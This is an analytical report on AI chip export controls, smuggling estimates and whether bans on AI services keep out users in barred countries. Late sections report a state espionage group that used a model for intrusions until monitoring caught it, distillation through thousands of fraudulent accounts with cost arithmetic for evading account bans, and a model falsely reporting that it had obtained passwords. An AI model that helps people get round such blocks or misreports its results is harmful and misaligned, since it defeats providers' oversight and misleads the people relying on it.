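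*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* (Burga, 2025) proposed that the export rules for a chip should depend on what can be verified about it. The AI Diffusion Rule allowed each company 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. The paper proposed cutting this to 200 in places with a higher risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore, but keeping the full allowance for chips with a security certificate. To earn the certificate, a chip would have to resist or reveal tampering. It would also have to either let BIS confirm regularly that it had not moved to a banned destination or lose much of its performance if misused.

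Access on proof is meant to give chip designers a commercial reason to develop security features that regulators cannot yet specify. Burga cites a precedent from 2016, when BIS exempted sensitive data from export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a high standard. All the large American cloud companies now offer services that meet that standard.

Burga also replies to the objection that an owner can simply disconnect a chip. A disconnected chip would stop confirming that it was in the right place, and BIS could concentrate on the chips that had stopped reporting. The disclosure argument for refusal is stronger here because nearly every honest owner can supply proof with almost no effort or expense. Some chips will still fail to report because they are broken or in storage, so BIS would need a quick way to rule those cases out.

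According to Burga, the plan had little downside because even if someone defeated the security features, buyers could get no more chips than the existing rule allowed. That was true because the plan only tightened limits. Under the stricter licensing of November 2026, BIS would have to relax a control to reward secure chips, so defeating a security feature could let more chips through than before.

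### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make some of these checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act, sponsored in the House by Republican Bill Huizenga and Democrat Bill Foster, passed the Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as mechanisms that BIS could require. It estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more staff, at a cost of $12 million up to 2031. Companies would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

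The committee's text gives the Commerce Department a year after enactment to impose the requirement. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits but does not require random ones. A company that knows when inspectors will come can prepare for them. The objection seems right, though the department could still choose random visits when it writes the rules.

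People in the industry disagree about whether tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster recalls Nvidia representatives telling him in technical discussions that they could of course do it, though they put nothing in writing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, complains that trade associations want proof that the technology works worldwide before anyone may deploy it. Nvidia's November requirement has weakened the claim that tracking is infeasible, but there is still no public test of how well tracking resists a determined smuggler.

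By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, as Congress has done every year for more than half a century.

The act would help officials find diverted chips but not switch them off. Foster plans to propose a stricter bill in 2027 that would require each advanced processor to verify an operating licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Nvidia has opposed remote disabling, arguing that a hidden switch would give hackers a way into the chip, as quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*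 (2025). That is a serious objection to a remote switch, but a much weaker one to a system that only measures how long a chip takes to reply.

### Trusted access to models

A developer can sell a hosted model with different safeguards to different users. Trusted access means giving stronger or less guarded capabilities only to users who have passed a check. The main programmes are for computer security and biology, where ordinary safeguards block a good deal of legitimate work.

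OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals verify their identity, and companies can apply for whole teams. Approved users get fewer refusals when they look for vulnerabilities, but the company's rules still forbid stealing data, making malware and testing systems without permission. In April OpenAI added higher tiers for vetted defenders, with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses less and can help analyse software without its source code. OpenAI warned that it might set tighter limits for customers whose activity it could not see, such as those whose agreements bar it from storing any of their data.

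Anthropic was more selective with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced the same month and did not release to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about a dozen launch partners, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Security professionals could apply separately through a Cyber Verification Program to use the less powerful Opus 4.7 for work such as authorised attacks on their clients' systems.

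OpenAI first offered its life sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, to qualified business customers in the United States. They had to show a legitimate research purpose, internal controls against misuse and a secure way to manage who could use the model. Those conditions suit a pharmaceutical company, but a university group in Nairobi or an independent researcher would have been ineligible, even if their work was harmless.

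Developers also must decide which of their own employees may use unreleased models. The government's June 2026 order to Anthropic covered the company's foreign staff as well as its customers. Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* argues for a published framework that would vet foreign employees according to the sensitivity of their access. Someone who can copy model weights or run tests for biological weapons risks would face closer checks than someone in an ordinary role. A week before the order, a presidential memorandum had listed help with personnel vetting among the services that security agencies might offer AI companies.

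The case for proof is probably strongest here. An employer can interview its staff, check their references and watch what they do on company systems, while a provider may know a customer only by an email address and a payment card. Vetting still cannot rule out a foreign government later pressuring an employee's family.

### What a check leaves open

A developer can confirm a user's name from a passport scan, but not the user's purpose. The state-sponsored operators who presented their work to Anthropic as security testing might have set up a real security firm and had it verified. Supporters reply that a verified user has more to lose, and that the developer can compare what the user does with what the user declared. This reply is good for hosted models but weaker for chips, because the seller can't monitor them or take them back.

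Avellar and Grunewald accept that most of their mechanisms rely partly on information from the people under suspicion. They argue that each still makes cheating somewhat harder, and that the difficulty compounds when regulators combine several. How much it compounds depends on whether the checks fail independently. Three independent checks that each catch half of all cheats will together catch 87.5 per cent. But enhanced KYC, an audit of that KYC and a line-of-business comparison all draw on much the same company records, so a front company with convincing records might pass all three. The second and third checks would then add very little. Pairing company records with a timing test or a surprise visit should catch more.

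Verified customers can also resell what they receive. Location tests and repeated audits address this for hardware because they continue after the sale. Rented computing is harder to track because a customer can resell access without moving any hardware. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies share information about customers, as banks do to detect fraud, so that they can catch users who split their work among several companies. A verified firm can also pass a stranger's requests to a model through its own account, and the developer would have to detect this from the requests themselves.

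Checks also tend to favour large companies in friendly countries. Eligibility rules and legal work are probably larger obstacles for others than the direct cost of an audit. Aarne and Grunewald's figures imply about $3,000 per inspection, which even a laboratory with a few dozen chips could afford. When Washington relaxed its June order, it began with a list of trusted partners. One remedy is to exempt small purchases, as Burga's limit of 200 chips would have done. But Burga also notes that a smuggler can set up a shell company for a few thousand dollars. To collect 10,000 chips, the smuggler would need 50 shell companies under a 200-chip limit, compared with six under a 1,700-chip limit. The lower limit makes smuggling more laborious, but a patient organisation could still do it.

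Some governments will not allow foreign inspectors in. Timing tests partly avoid this problem, because the landmark can be in a neighbouring country, but they help much less when the government itself wants to cheat. Burga would not sell even certified chips to China or Russia, arguing that a motivated state could eventually defeat any security feature. Buyers in those countries therefore could not get access by offering proof.

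A government can also let inspectors in and still mislead them. Avellar and Grunewald recall that the International Atomic Energy Agency's early inspections concentrated on declared facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. The agency later began to use a much wider range of information about each country. A regulator that checked only registered data centres could make the same mistake, so it would also need customs data, intelligence and reports from chip sellers to look for undeclared sites.

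## How much controlled hardware still arrives

No government publishes a count of smuggled AI chips. Researchers extrapolate from the deals that journalists and prosecutors have uncovered, and their central estimates suggest that several hundred thousand advanced chips had reached China in breach of US controls by the end of 2025. The margins of error are very wide, mainly because nobody knows what share of the smuggling those deals represent.

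Smuggling on this scale seems to have begun at least a year after the first controls. Gregory Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told the House science committee that there was no public evidence of it before October 2023, the month BIS banned the slightly weaker chips Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers. His industry sources said large operations were moving H100s by early 2024. In October 2023, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for CNAS, estimated a 50% chance that more than 12,500 chips would get through in 2024 if Chinese buyers made a concerted effort. Their later estimate for that year was about eleven times as high.

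### The CNAS estimate for 2024

In a report for CNAS, Grunewald and Fist gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024, in a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They drew on reports from six news outlets, some of which had interviewed smugglers, and on their own search of three Chinese online marketplaces. The search found 57 listings for controlled servers and 75 for individual cards. Among sellers who disclosed their stock, those selling servers had an average of 1,200 chips and those selling cards had an average of 400. Applying those averages to every listing gives a total of about 98,000 chips. Grunewald and Fist used the listings only as evidence that a market existed, because some were probably fake and large buyers are more likely to negotiate privately.

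The estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and records the spread of results. Most of the total comes from small resellers. CNAS assumed that between 38 and 150 of them were operating, based on a *Wall Street Journal* count of about 70, and that each sold an average of between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. The geometric midpoints of those ranges are about 75 resellers and 130 chips a month each, which gives roughly 118,000 chips a year.

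Sales per reseller are the weakest input. The news reports implied an average of about 200 chips a year, which would bring the total for 75 resellers down to 15,000. CNAS assumed higher sales because reporters had also found single deals of 2,000 to 4,800 chips, which put a few resellers far above that average. The assumption is reasonable, but the top of its range is almost 60 times the bottom, and the total changes in proportion.

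CNAS also modelled a second route, in which one to ten Asian cloud companies act as fronts, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40 to 99 per cent of them. CNAS gave this route only about a one in five chance of being in use in 2024, always alongside the resellers. That probability now seems low, at least for 2025, because the largest cases alleged since then look more like this route. However, CNAS concentrated on ways that smuggling could succeed and expected its figures to understate the difficulties.

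### Estimates through 2025

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, gives the most detailed estimate for later years. It puts the number of chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the amount of hardware that matches an H100's peak speed at 8-bit operations.

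Epoch reached this figure by averaging two estimates. The first is based on chips that prosecutors or journalists say left the legal supply chain. The second is based on the number of sellers in China and what they sell. It borrows much of the CNAS model, so its agreement with CNAS is only weak confirmation.

A rough version of the first calculation shows that most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing what share of smuggling comes to light. The alleged cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch discounts the two largest because many of the chips may not have reached China, and using the middle of its range for each discount reduces the total to about 190,000. Epoch also assumes that reports are about 80 per cent accurate, which reduces the total to about 153,000. If a quarter of smuggling comes to light, the true total is four times that, or about 610,000, close to Epoch's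 median of 530,000 for this method. If 10 per cent comes to light, the total is 1.5 million, and if 80 per cent does, it is 190,000. Those two results nearly span Epoch's range for this method, 180,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch based its detection rate partly on research estimating that authorities catch 25 per cent of tax evasion and 33 per cent of corporate fraud. Chip smuggling may be easier to detect, because a single arrest can expose years of earlier shipments, or harder, because BIS has so little money for the work. CNAS put the agency's 2024 enforcement budget for all goods at $55 million, and smugglers' profits from just three reported cases at about $140 million.

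When investigators uncover more cases, any estimate of this kind rises unless researchers also raise the detection rate they assume, so better enforcement can look like more smuggling.

How much the smuggling matters depends on how much computing power China obtained in other ways. Epoch's figures imply about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and domestic production through 2025. Legal imports of the H20, the weaker chip Nvidia made for China, account for about 220,000 of these.

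| Smuggled computing through 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share of China's total |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom of Epoch's range | 290,000 | About a fifth |
| Median | 660,000 | About a third |
| Top of Epoch's range | 1,600,000 | More than half |

CNAS had estimated a much smaller share for 2024, with smuggled chips providing a median of 10 per cent of the computing China acquired for training models and 6 per cent for running them. It counted a large supply of Huawei processors in China's total, including 750,000 to 1.1 million that Huawei could assemble from parts made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. US authorities were investigating TSMC over those parts, so some of the processors that CNAS did not count as smuggled may also have breached the controls.

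Smuggled chips also became more powerful. Epoch's median estimate rises by about two-thirds, from 169,000 chips in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025, but their computing power triples, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch attributes this to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which it thinks made up about half of the 2025 total. The newsletter ChinaTalk's 2025 estimate, which builds on the CNAS figure, includes fewer Blackwells and comes to 312,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs know-your-customer checks to find out how its rules are being circumvented.

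Trade statistics provide a check that does not rely on smugglers talking to reporters. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smugglers have more reason to deceive Malaysian customs than Chinese customs, because selling these chips is legal in China. At $35,000 per chip, the $3.2 billion gap would pay for about 91,000 chips, or a fifth of Epoch's two-year total. Some of the gap may have causes other than smuggling. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are sending them, so a Malaysian server that reached China through Singapore could count as trade between Malaysia and China only in China's figures.

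### What prosecutors have proved

Two cases account for most of the chips in the alleged total, and no court has ruled on either. Of the 282,000 H100-equivalents, Epoch attributes about 141,000 to the Super Micro indictment and 111,000 to Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation. The Megaspeed figure is based on the gap of 50,000 between the 136,000 chips the company reportedly imported and the 86,000 that Nvidia found at its sites. Epoch considers it possible that anywhere from none to all of the missing chips went to China.

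The best-established case is much smaller. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. They exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, with the help of more than $50 million in wire transfers from China. Federal agents seized over $50 million in chips and cash. The local US attorney called theirs the first conviction in an AI diversion case, according to KEDT (2025), a Texas public broadcaster.

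Even in this case, the headline figure of $160 million overstates how much hardware reached China. Epoch, citing the plea deal, reports that 1,776 chips are believed to have arrived. At $35,000 each, $160 million would have bought about 4,600 chips, so probably well under half of the chips in the case reached China.

Prosecutors charged two other men, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, in connection with the network. They allege that Gong's workers replaced Nvidia labels with those of an invented brand, and that Yuan helped organise inspections of the relabelled chips and discussed giving the authorities false information about the customer. Neither man had been convicted when the Justice Department announced the case in December 2025.

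In the March 2026 Super Micro indictment, prosecutors allege that employees sold $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that could not have stored or used so many, and that the company sent most of them on to China. The indictment states that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025. Epoch infers from other passages that prosecutors believe at least half of the $2.5 billion of servers ended up there.

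On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of the Californian company Earthmade Computer. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes a three-count indictment. In one example from the indictment, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), Earthmade ordered 27 servers with H100 chips for about $7.6 million, or roughly $35,000 per chip if each server held the usual eight. A packing list gave their destination as Kuala Lumpur, but an alleged accomplice soon emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China.

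The alleged exports took place in 2023 and 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*, so cases from those years were still becoming public two years later. At the same price per chip, $300 million would buy about 8,500 H100s, adding only 3 per cent to Epoch's alleged total.

| Case | Made public | Sum at stake | Guilty plea or charge |
|---|---|---|---|
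| Three people in Singapore | Early 2025 | $390 million | Charged with fraud |
| Hsu and Hao Global | December 2025 | At least $160 million, including attempts | Guilty pleas |
| Super Micro employees | March 2026 | $2.5 billion | Charged |
| Lui, Earthmade | October 2026 | More than $300 million | Charged |

Guilty pleas cover about 5 per cent of the money in these four cases. Rajaraman and colleagues describe another case, in which prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two Chinese nationals in August 2025 over shipments that allegedly began in October 2022, the month of the first controls. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the US government had until June to decide on formal charges against three other people. Taiwan indicted nine people in September 2026 over exports of B300 chips to China, according to Tom's Hardware.

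### The parallel with Russia

Trade in restricted goods with Russia is easier to measure than the smuggling of AI hardware into China. Many countries publish detailed customs data, and investigators could identify the chips in Russian weapons that Ukrainian soldiers recovered. CNAS points out that nobody in China has a similar opportunity or motive to find smuggled AI hardware.

*The Eurasian Roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2023) examines exports from the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States after Western governments imposed sanctions on Russia in 2022. Direct exports to Russia collapsed, while exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose, especially of goods banned from export to Russia. This is consistent with traders sending the goods on to Russia, though trade through these three countries replaced only a small part of the lost direct trade. Other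 goods went through larger economies. Shipments of US chips from China to Russia rose from $51 million in 2021 to over $570 million in 2022, according to customs data from Nikkei Asia cited by CNAS.

Russia has paid more as a result. Economists at the Bank of Finland found that the prices of export-controlled goods sold by China to Russia rose by 87 per cent on average between 2021 and 2024, while those of similar goods sold to other countries rose by only 9 per cent. A buyer with an unchanged budget would get 47 per cent less. A restriction can therefore leave goods widely available and still reduce how much the target can afford. The value of trade alone would hide this reduction, because higher prices raise the total.

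It is less clear that AI chip prices have risen as much. Nover's *Middlemen help US chips into China and Russia* describes reports that an Indian pharmaceutical company sold more than 1,000 servers with H100 chips to Russian firms in 2024. CNAS puts the shipments at nearly 9,000 chips worth $300 million. That is about $33,000 per chip, slightly less than Earthmade paid an American manufacturer, although the reported value may not be what the Russian buyers finally paid.

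CNAS found that chips smuggled into China usually arrived within weeks and at only a modest premium, but Epoch's case data suggest a larger one. One broker's chips, worth $180 million at the manufacturer's price, sold for $230 million, a 28 per cent markup, and another's doubled in price from about $50 million to $103 million. At those markups, a buyer with a fixed budget gets between 22 and 51 per cent fewer chips.

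### What share evades the controls

How much smuggling weakens the controls depends on both the number of chips smuggled and the number China would have bought without the controls. Epoch's median estimate of smuggled chips is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing, which implies a global total of about 22 million H100-equivalents. If China would have held 20 per cent of that total without the controls, it would have had 4.4 million. It obtained 1.2 million legally or from its own factories, leaving a shortfall of 3.2 million, of which smugglers supplied about a fifth. If China would have held only 10 per cent, the shortfall was 1 million and smugglers supplied about two-thirds of it.

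Under the first assumption the controls have a substantial effect, and under the second they are mostly an inconvenience. The first is probably closer to the truth, since China has one of the world's largest technology industries. The calculation also assumes that China would have made just as many chips of its own without the controls, which probably makes the controls look less effective than they are. However, it leaves out the chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which Epoch did not count.

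### Who evades them

Most of the known buyers look commercial. An electrical appliance company placed the $120 million order for smuggled servers that CNAS cited. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, used Chinese government records to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach their users, including direct purchases by universities and research institutes.

DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, is the best-known company accused of using smuggled chips. It trained the models that made it famous, V3 and R1, on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. In December 2025 The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek was developing its next model on thousands of smuggled Blackwell chips. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of the scheme described. In February 2026 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained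 a model on Blackwells, but would not say how the government knew. DeepSeek had a motive, since its founder had said in 2024 that its problem was the bans on advanced chips, not money.

Less evidence is available about the military buyers the controls are mainly meant to stop. CNAS cites a 2022 study by Georgetown's CSET, which found that Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies were acquiring American chips despite restrictions on end users. In the Earthmade case, prosecutors allege that the buyers included the Chinese government. If they prove it, the case will be much better evidence of state involvement than most of the reporting on the resale market.

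This lack of evidence may partly reflect where people have looked. Journalists can see brokers who advertise for customers, but not a buyer who sets up its own shell company. Epoch assumes that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through brokers, so a count of sellers would miss the rest. A military or intelligence agency has good reasons to avoid a broker who advertises online.

Such a buyer may also need relatively few chips. Epoch's median estimate is that 466,000 chips arrived in 2024 and 2025 combined. If better enforcement had stopped 90% of them, about 47,000 would still have arrived. That is too few for a company building a 100,000-chip cluster, but an army that needed 5,000 and could outbid other customers would probably have got them.

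## Whether blocks on AI services keep users out

A person in a barred country needs only an account to use a hosted model, whereas a smuggled chip has to cross a border. OpenAI has refused to serve China, Russia and Iran since it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google set similar limits for its chatbot. Outsiders cannot see a provider's account records, so researchers testing whether these blocks worked had to look elsewhere for evidence of use.

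### ChatGPT in scientific papers

Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, looked for ChatGPT's style in preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. Early versions of ChatGPT overused words such as "delve" and "intricate". The researchers had ChatGPT polish thousands of abstracts written before it existed, then trained a classifier to tell the originals from the polished versions. On abstracts it had not been trained on, the classifier recognised 96 per cent of the polished ones in biology and medicine, and 93 per cent in a second collection, mostly of computer science, physics and mathematics. It wrongly flagged about 2 and 4 per cent of the originals, respectively.

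By August 2023 the classifier flagged about 12.6 per cent of new preprints. It flagged 22.3 per cent of those from China, compared with 11.1 per cent of those from countries where ChatGPT was legally available. A preprint counted as coming from a barred country only if all its authors worked in one.

Bao and colleagues summarise the overall gap as "7.7% higher usage" in restricted countries. The abstract of the version published in *Quantitative Science Studies* in 2025 uses the same wording (reproduced in Price, 2025, *Journal Article*). The figure is almost certainly in percentage points, because a 7.7 per cent increase on a base of 11 per cent would be less than one point, far too small to fit the paper's other results. The table shows how much more often the classifier flagged preprints from barred countries than those from other countries, after adjusting for subject and month.

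| Preprints compared | Up to 5 February 2023 | Up to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and medicine | 0.0 points | +7.9 points |
| Computer science, physics, mathematics and related fields | −2.1 points | +2.2 points |
| Asian countries where English is not an official language | −0.7 points | +2.2 points |

The first column covers the roughly ten weeks when ChatGPT was the only major chatbot open to the public. None of its three differences is statistically significant. The −2.1 becomes significant, at −2.5 or −2.9, if each preprint is assigned to the country of its first or last author alone. But up to 1.7 points of this early shortfall may be classifier error rather than an effect of the block, because in the same collection the classifier flagged 4.5 per cent of pre-ChatGPT abstracts from countries with access and only 2.8 per cent of those from barred countries.

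The later gap is good evidence that many scientists in China used ChatGPT despite the block, but the block may still have reduced use. Chinese scientists have to publish in English, so a tool that polishes English prose is more valuable to them than to scientists in Britain or the United States. If 30 per cent of Chinese abstracts would have shown signs of ChatGPT without the block, the observed 22 per cent would mean that the block cut use by about a quarter, even though use was still twice as high as elsewhere.

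Bao and colleagues anticipated this objection, so they compared Asian countries with one another. They reasoned that scientists in South Korea also need help with English, so if the block were greatly reducing use in China, use there should have been lower than in South Korea. It was slightly higher. But blocking a writing tool is unlikely to make anyone use it more, so the higher use in China suggests that demand still differed between these countries. If so, the comparison cannot rule out a moderate effect of the block.

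A better test would follow the same countries before and after a change in the rules. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Vietnam in the second half of 2023. But almost all the preprints from barred countries came from China, Russia and Iran, so there may have been too few from the newly opened countries for a useful comparison.

Users in mainland China faced a second block, government censorship. In March and April 2024, Berger and Shavitt (2024), in *Measuring DNS Censorship of Generative AI Platforms*, queried more than 124,000 Chinese DNS servers, which translate website names into numerical addresses. For ChatGPT's website, 97 per cent of the answers were wrong, a sign of censorship. The same servers gave correct answers for Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard, and almost no Hong Kong servers blocked ChatGPT. This method detects only one kind of censorship, so the Chinese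 authorities may have blocked other services in ways it missed. The preprint study groups Hong Kong with the mainland and so measures the combined effect of OpenAI's refusal and Chinese censorship. If many scientists got past both, OpenAI's refusal alone was probably a weak obstacle for people like them.

Scientists may also be unusually good at getting around blocks, as Bao and colleagues acknowledge. The study counts abstracts, not people or tasks. The data therefore don't distinguish someone who borrowed a colleague's account once to improve a paragraph from someone who used ChatGPT all day.

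The benefit to these users seems to have been small. In biology and medicine, preprints that showed signs of ChatGPT use ranked about two percentiles higher in views and downloads than comparable preprints, but did not differ significantly in citations or in the standing of the journals that later published them. In the refusal threshold, B may be low for a scientist who only wants smoother prose, but it could be much higher for one who uses the model to write software, and abstracts would not reveal that use.

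### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy offers a cleaner test because the same people lost access almost overnight and later got it back. ChatGPT was unavailable there from 31 March to 28 April 2023, after the Italian data protection authority objected to OpenAI's handling of personal data, according to the conference paper *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans* (2024).

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) contains the best-known finding about Italy's ban. The study compared more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. In the first two working days after the ban, Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation were about half as likely as before to release a new version of their software. The effect disappeared over the next three working days. This result was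 widely reported as a 50 per cent fall in output, but it measured only releases, which were rare, occurring on about 2.4 per cent of user-days. Total activity did not fall significantly, and programmers who listed no organisation showed no effect.

The same economists have since replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which adds Spain, increases the sample to more than 36,000 users and compares four working days on either side of the ban. They no longer find an overall fall in output. Italian users closed fewer issues (reported bugs and other open tasks), but those with newer accounts did more. Their chance of producing something on a given day rose by about two percentage points, from a base of 23 per cent, and other programmers accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes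 in code may have slowed beginners down, or that the chatbot was a distraction.

These results are fragile too. After a correction for the number of outcomes tested, the increase in accepted changes remains clearly significant, but the increase in the amount of work is at best borderline significant. The ban also left GitHub's AI coding assistant available, so most programmers who wanted AI help could still get it legally.

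Italian programmers' work changed after the ban, which should not have happened if all of them had got round it on the first morning. The effect on less experienced users peaked on the second working day and then shrank, which would fit a block that kept some people out for a few days.

Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, followed a similar pattern. On Monday 3 April, the first working day of the ban, VPN searches were 52 points higher on an index of Google search interest than Kreitmeir and Raschky would have expected from the trend in other EU countries. They averaged 21 points higher over the whole week. Use of one part of Tor, an anonymity network, also rose by about 9 per cent. By Thursday the surge in searches had largely faded. The economists think people had found a way back to ChatGPT by then, but some may have given up, and the search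 data do not show how many did.

Another study, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, found that the ban did reduce use. It examined financial analysts' writing with tools that detect AI-generated text. When the ban began, Italian analysts used AI less and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. A quiet month for company news would not explain the difference, because it would have affected both groups.

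Analysts may have obeyed the ban more than programmers did because they tend to work for closely supervised firms. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many organisations forbid VPNs on their networks. If so, the ban worked best on people whose employers already monitored them and who were presumably among the least likely to misuse the service. The selection problem also begins with cautious users leaving first.

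### How far evidence from 2023 still applies

Both the preprint study and the Italian studies describe a period when ChatGPT was new and had few rivals. Providers have since tightened their checks, which should make evasion harder. Users in China also now have much better domestic models, so they should have less reason to evade blocks for routine work. Someone there who still evades the blocks to use an American model in 2026 probably wants something that domestic models do not offer.

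The method has also aged. A classifier trained on text from one 2022 model is unlikely to recognise text from its successors, and writers who have heard that "delve" suggests AI use can delete it. Liang (2025) used shifts in word frequency to estimate that AI had modified up to 22 per cent of computer science papers and up to 9 per cent of mathematics papers. Those figures show how common the practice has become, but not whether a block works. For 2025 and 2026, most of the public evidence on evasion comes from the companies that run the services.

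### From countries to owners

On 9 July 2024 OpenAI began to block traffic to its API from countries it did not support. According to Bao and colleagues, it acted after continuing to detect such traffic from China. Almost 20 months after ChatGPT launched, then, enough Chinese developers were still reaching OpenAI's models for the company to take further measures. The preprint study ends in March 2024, so its results describe the looser enforcement before the block.

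The new block probably mattered more to businesses than to individuals. A company that builds a product on someone else's model needs the connection to work around the clock, and even a brief interruption could drive customers away, whereas a scientist who wants help polishing an abstract can wait until the evening. Some businesses also had a lawful alternative, since Microsoft said at the time that eligible customers in China could still use OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service.

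A geographic block misses foreign subsidiaries, so in September 2025 Anthropic changed its terms to exclude any organisation more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported countries, wherever it operates. Anthropic argued that such subsidiaries could be legally obliged to share data with their home governments or help those governments' intelligence services, and that they could use its models to develop competing ones. Later in September, BIS adopted a similar test for companies on the Entity List.

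The ownership rule should keep out most of the large, reputable companies it covers, because they publish who owns them and will generally leave if the terms require it. A company that hides its owners can still sign up, because Anthropic has no better access to foreign share registers than a chip exporter has. But the rule gives Anthropic a clear contractual reason to close the account if it discovers who the owners are, even if the customer has done nothing else wrong.

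### Spies and rival laboratories

The espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 is the clearest case of a block failing against a state. In a report that November, Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002. China was already on the company's list of unsupported countries, so if the attribution is right, the geographic block did not keep the operators out.

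Anthropic's monitoring caught the group, but only after it had done some harm. The group broke into a small number of its targets. The company says it spent about ten days mapping the operation, closing accounts as it identified them and notifying the organisations affected. The model sometimes hindered its operators by reporting that it had obtained passwords that did not work. Anthropic published few technical details that outside researchers could use to check its account, and they have to trust the company on the attribution in particular.

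The other case is commercial. Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using distillation to extract its models' capabilities in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Distillation means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one, which developers often do legitimately with their own models. Anthropic counts more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reports the same total but attributes it to Anthropic, so it is not independent confirmation.

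The two numbers give an average of about 670 exchanges per account, few enough that many of the accounts could have looked like those of ordinary busy customers. Closing accounts one at a time may not deter a company. If a false account costs $10 to set up and better detection by Anthropic halves the average to 335 exchanges, the developers would need 48,000 accounts instead of 24,000 to get the same amount of material. Their set-up costs would rise from $240,000 to $480,000. That is very little for a company that trains large models, but $10 and an hour of trouble could easily be too much for a student who wants help with one essay.

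Bao and colleagues mention a similar pattern in research on digital piracy, where bans are unlikely to end copying but may discourage casual users more than professional ones. A country block on an AI service probably also reduces use among people with little reason to get in, as it seems to have done with Italian analysts, but does much less against an organisation with a budget and staff. The block may be worth having if a government is mainly concerned about petty fraud, but most of the protection against a foreign intelligence agency has to come from what the provider does after the agency has got in.

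The provider of a hosted model can at least cut off the users it detects, but this helps more against some harms than others. When Anthropic closed the espionage group's accounts, the group lost its tool in the middle of an operation. But a developer that has collected 10 million answers can keep training on them after losing its accounts. To counter distillation, a provider has to detect the campaign early or reveal less in its answers, which would also make the service less useful to honest customers.

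The company reports cannot show how often detection comes in time, because they describe only the campaigns that the companies caught. The companies also have an interest in the conclusion. A developer that reports foreign misuse shows that its monitoring works, and accusing Chinese competitors of copying may help it obtain tighter controls on them. The reports should not be dismissed, since a company also risks some embarrassment by admitting that spies used its product, but these interests make it more important to have figures that outsiders can check.

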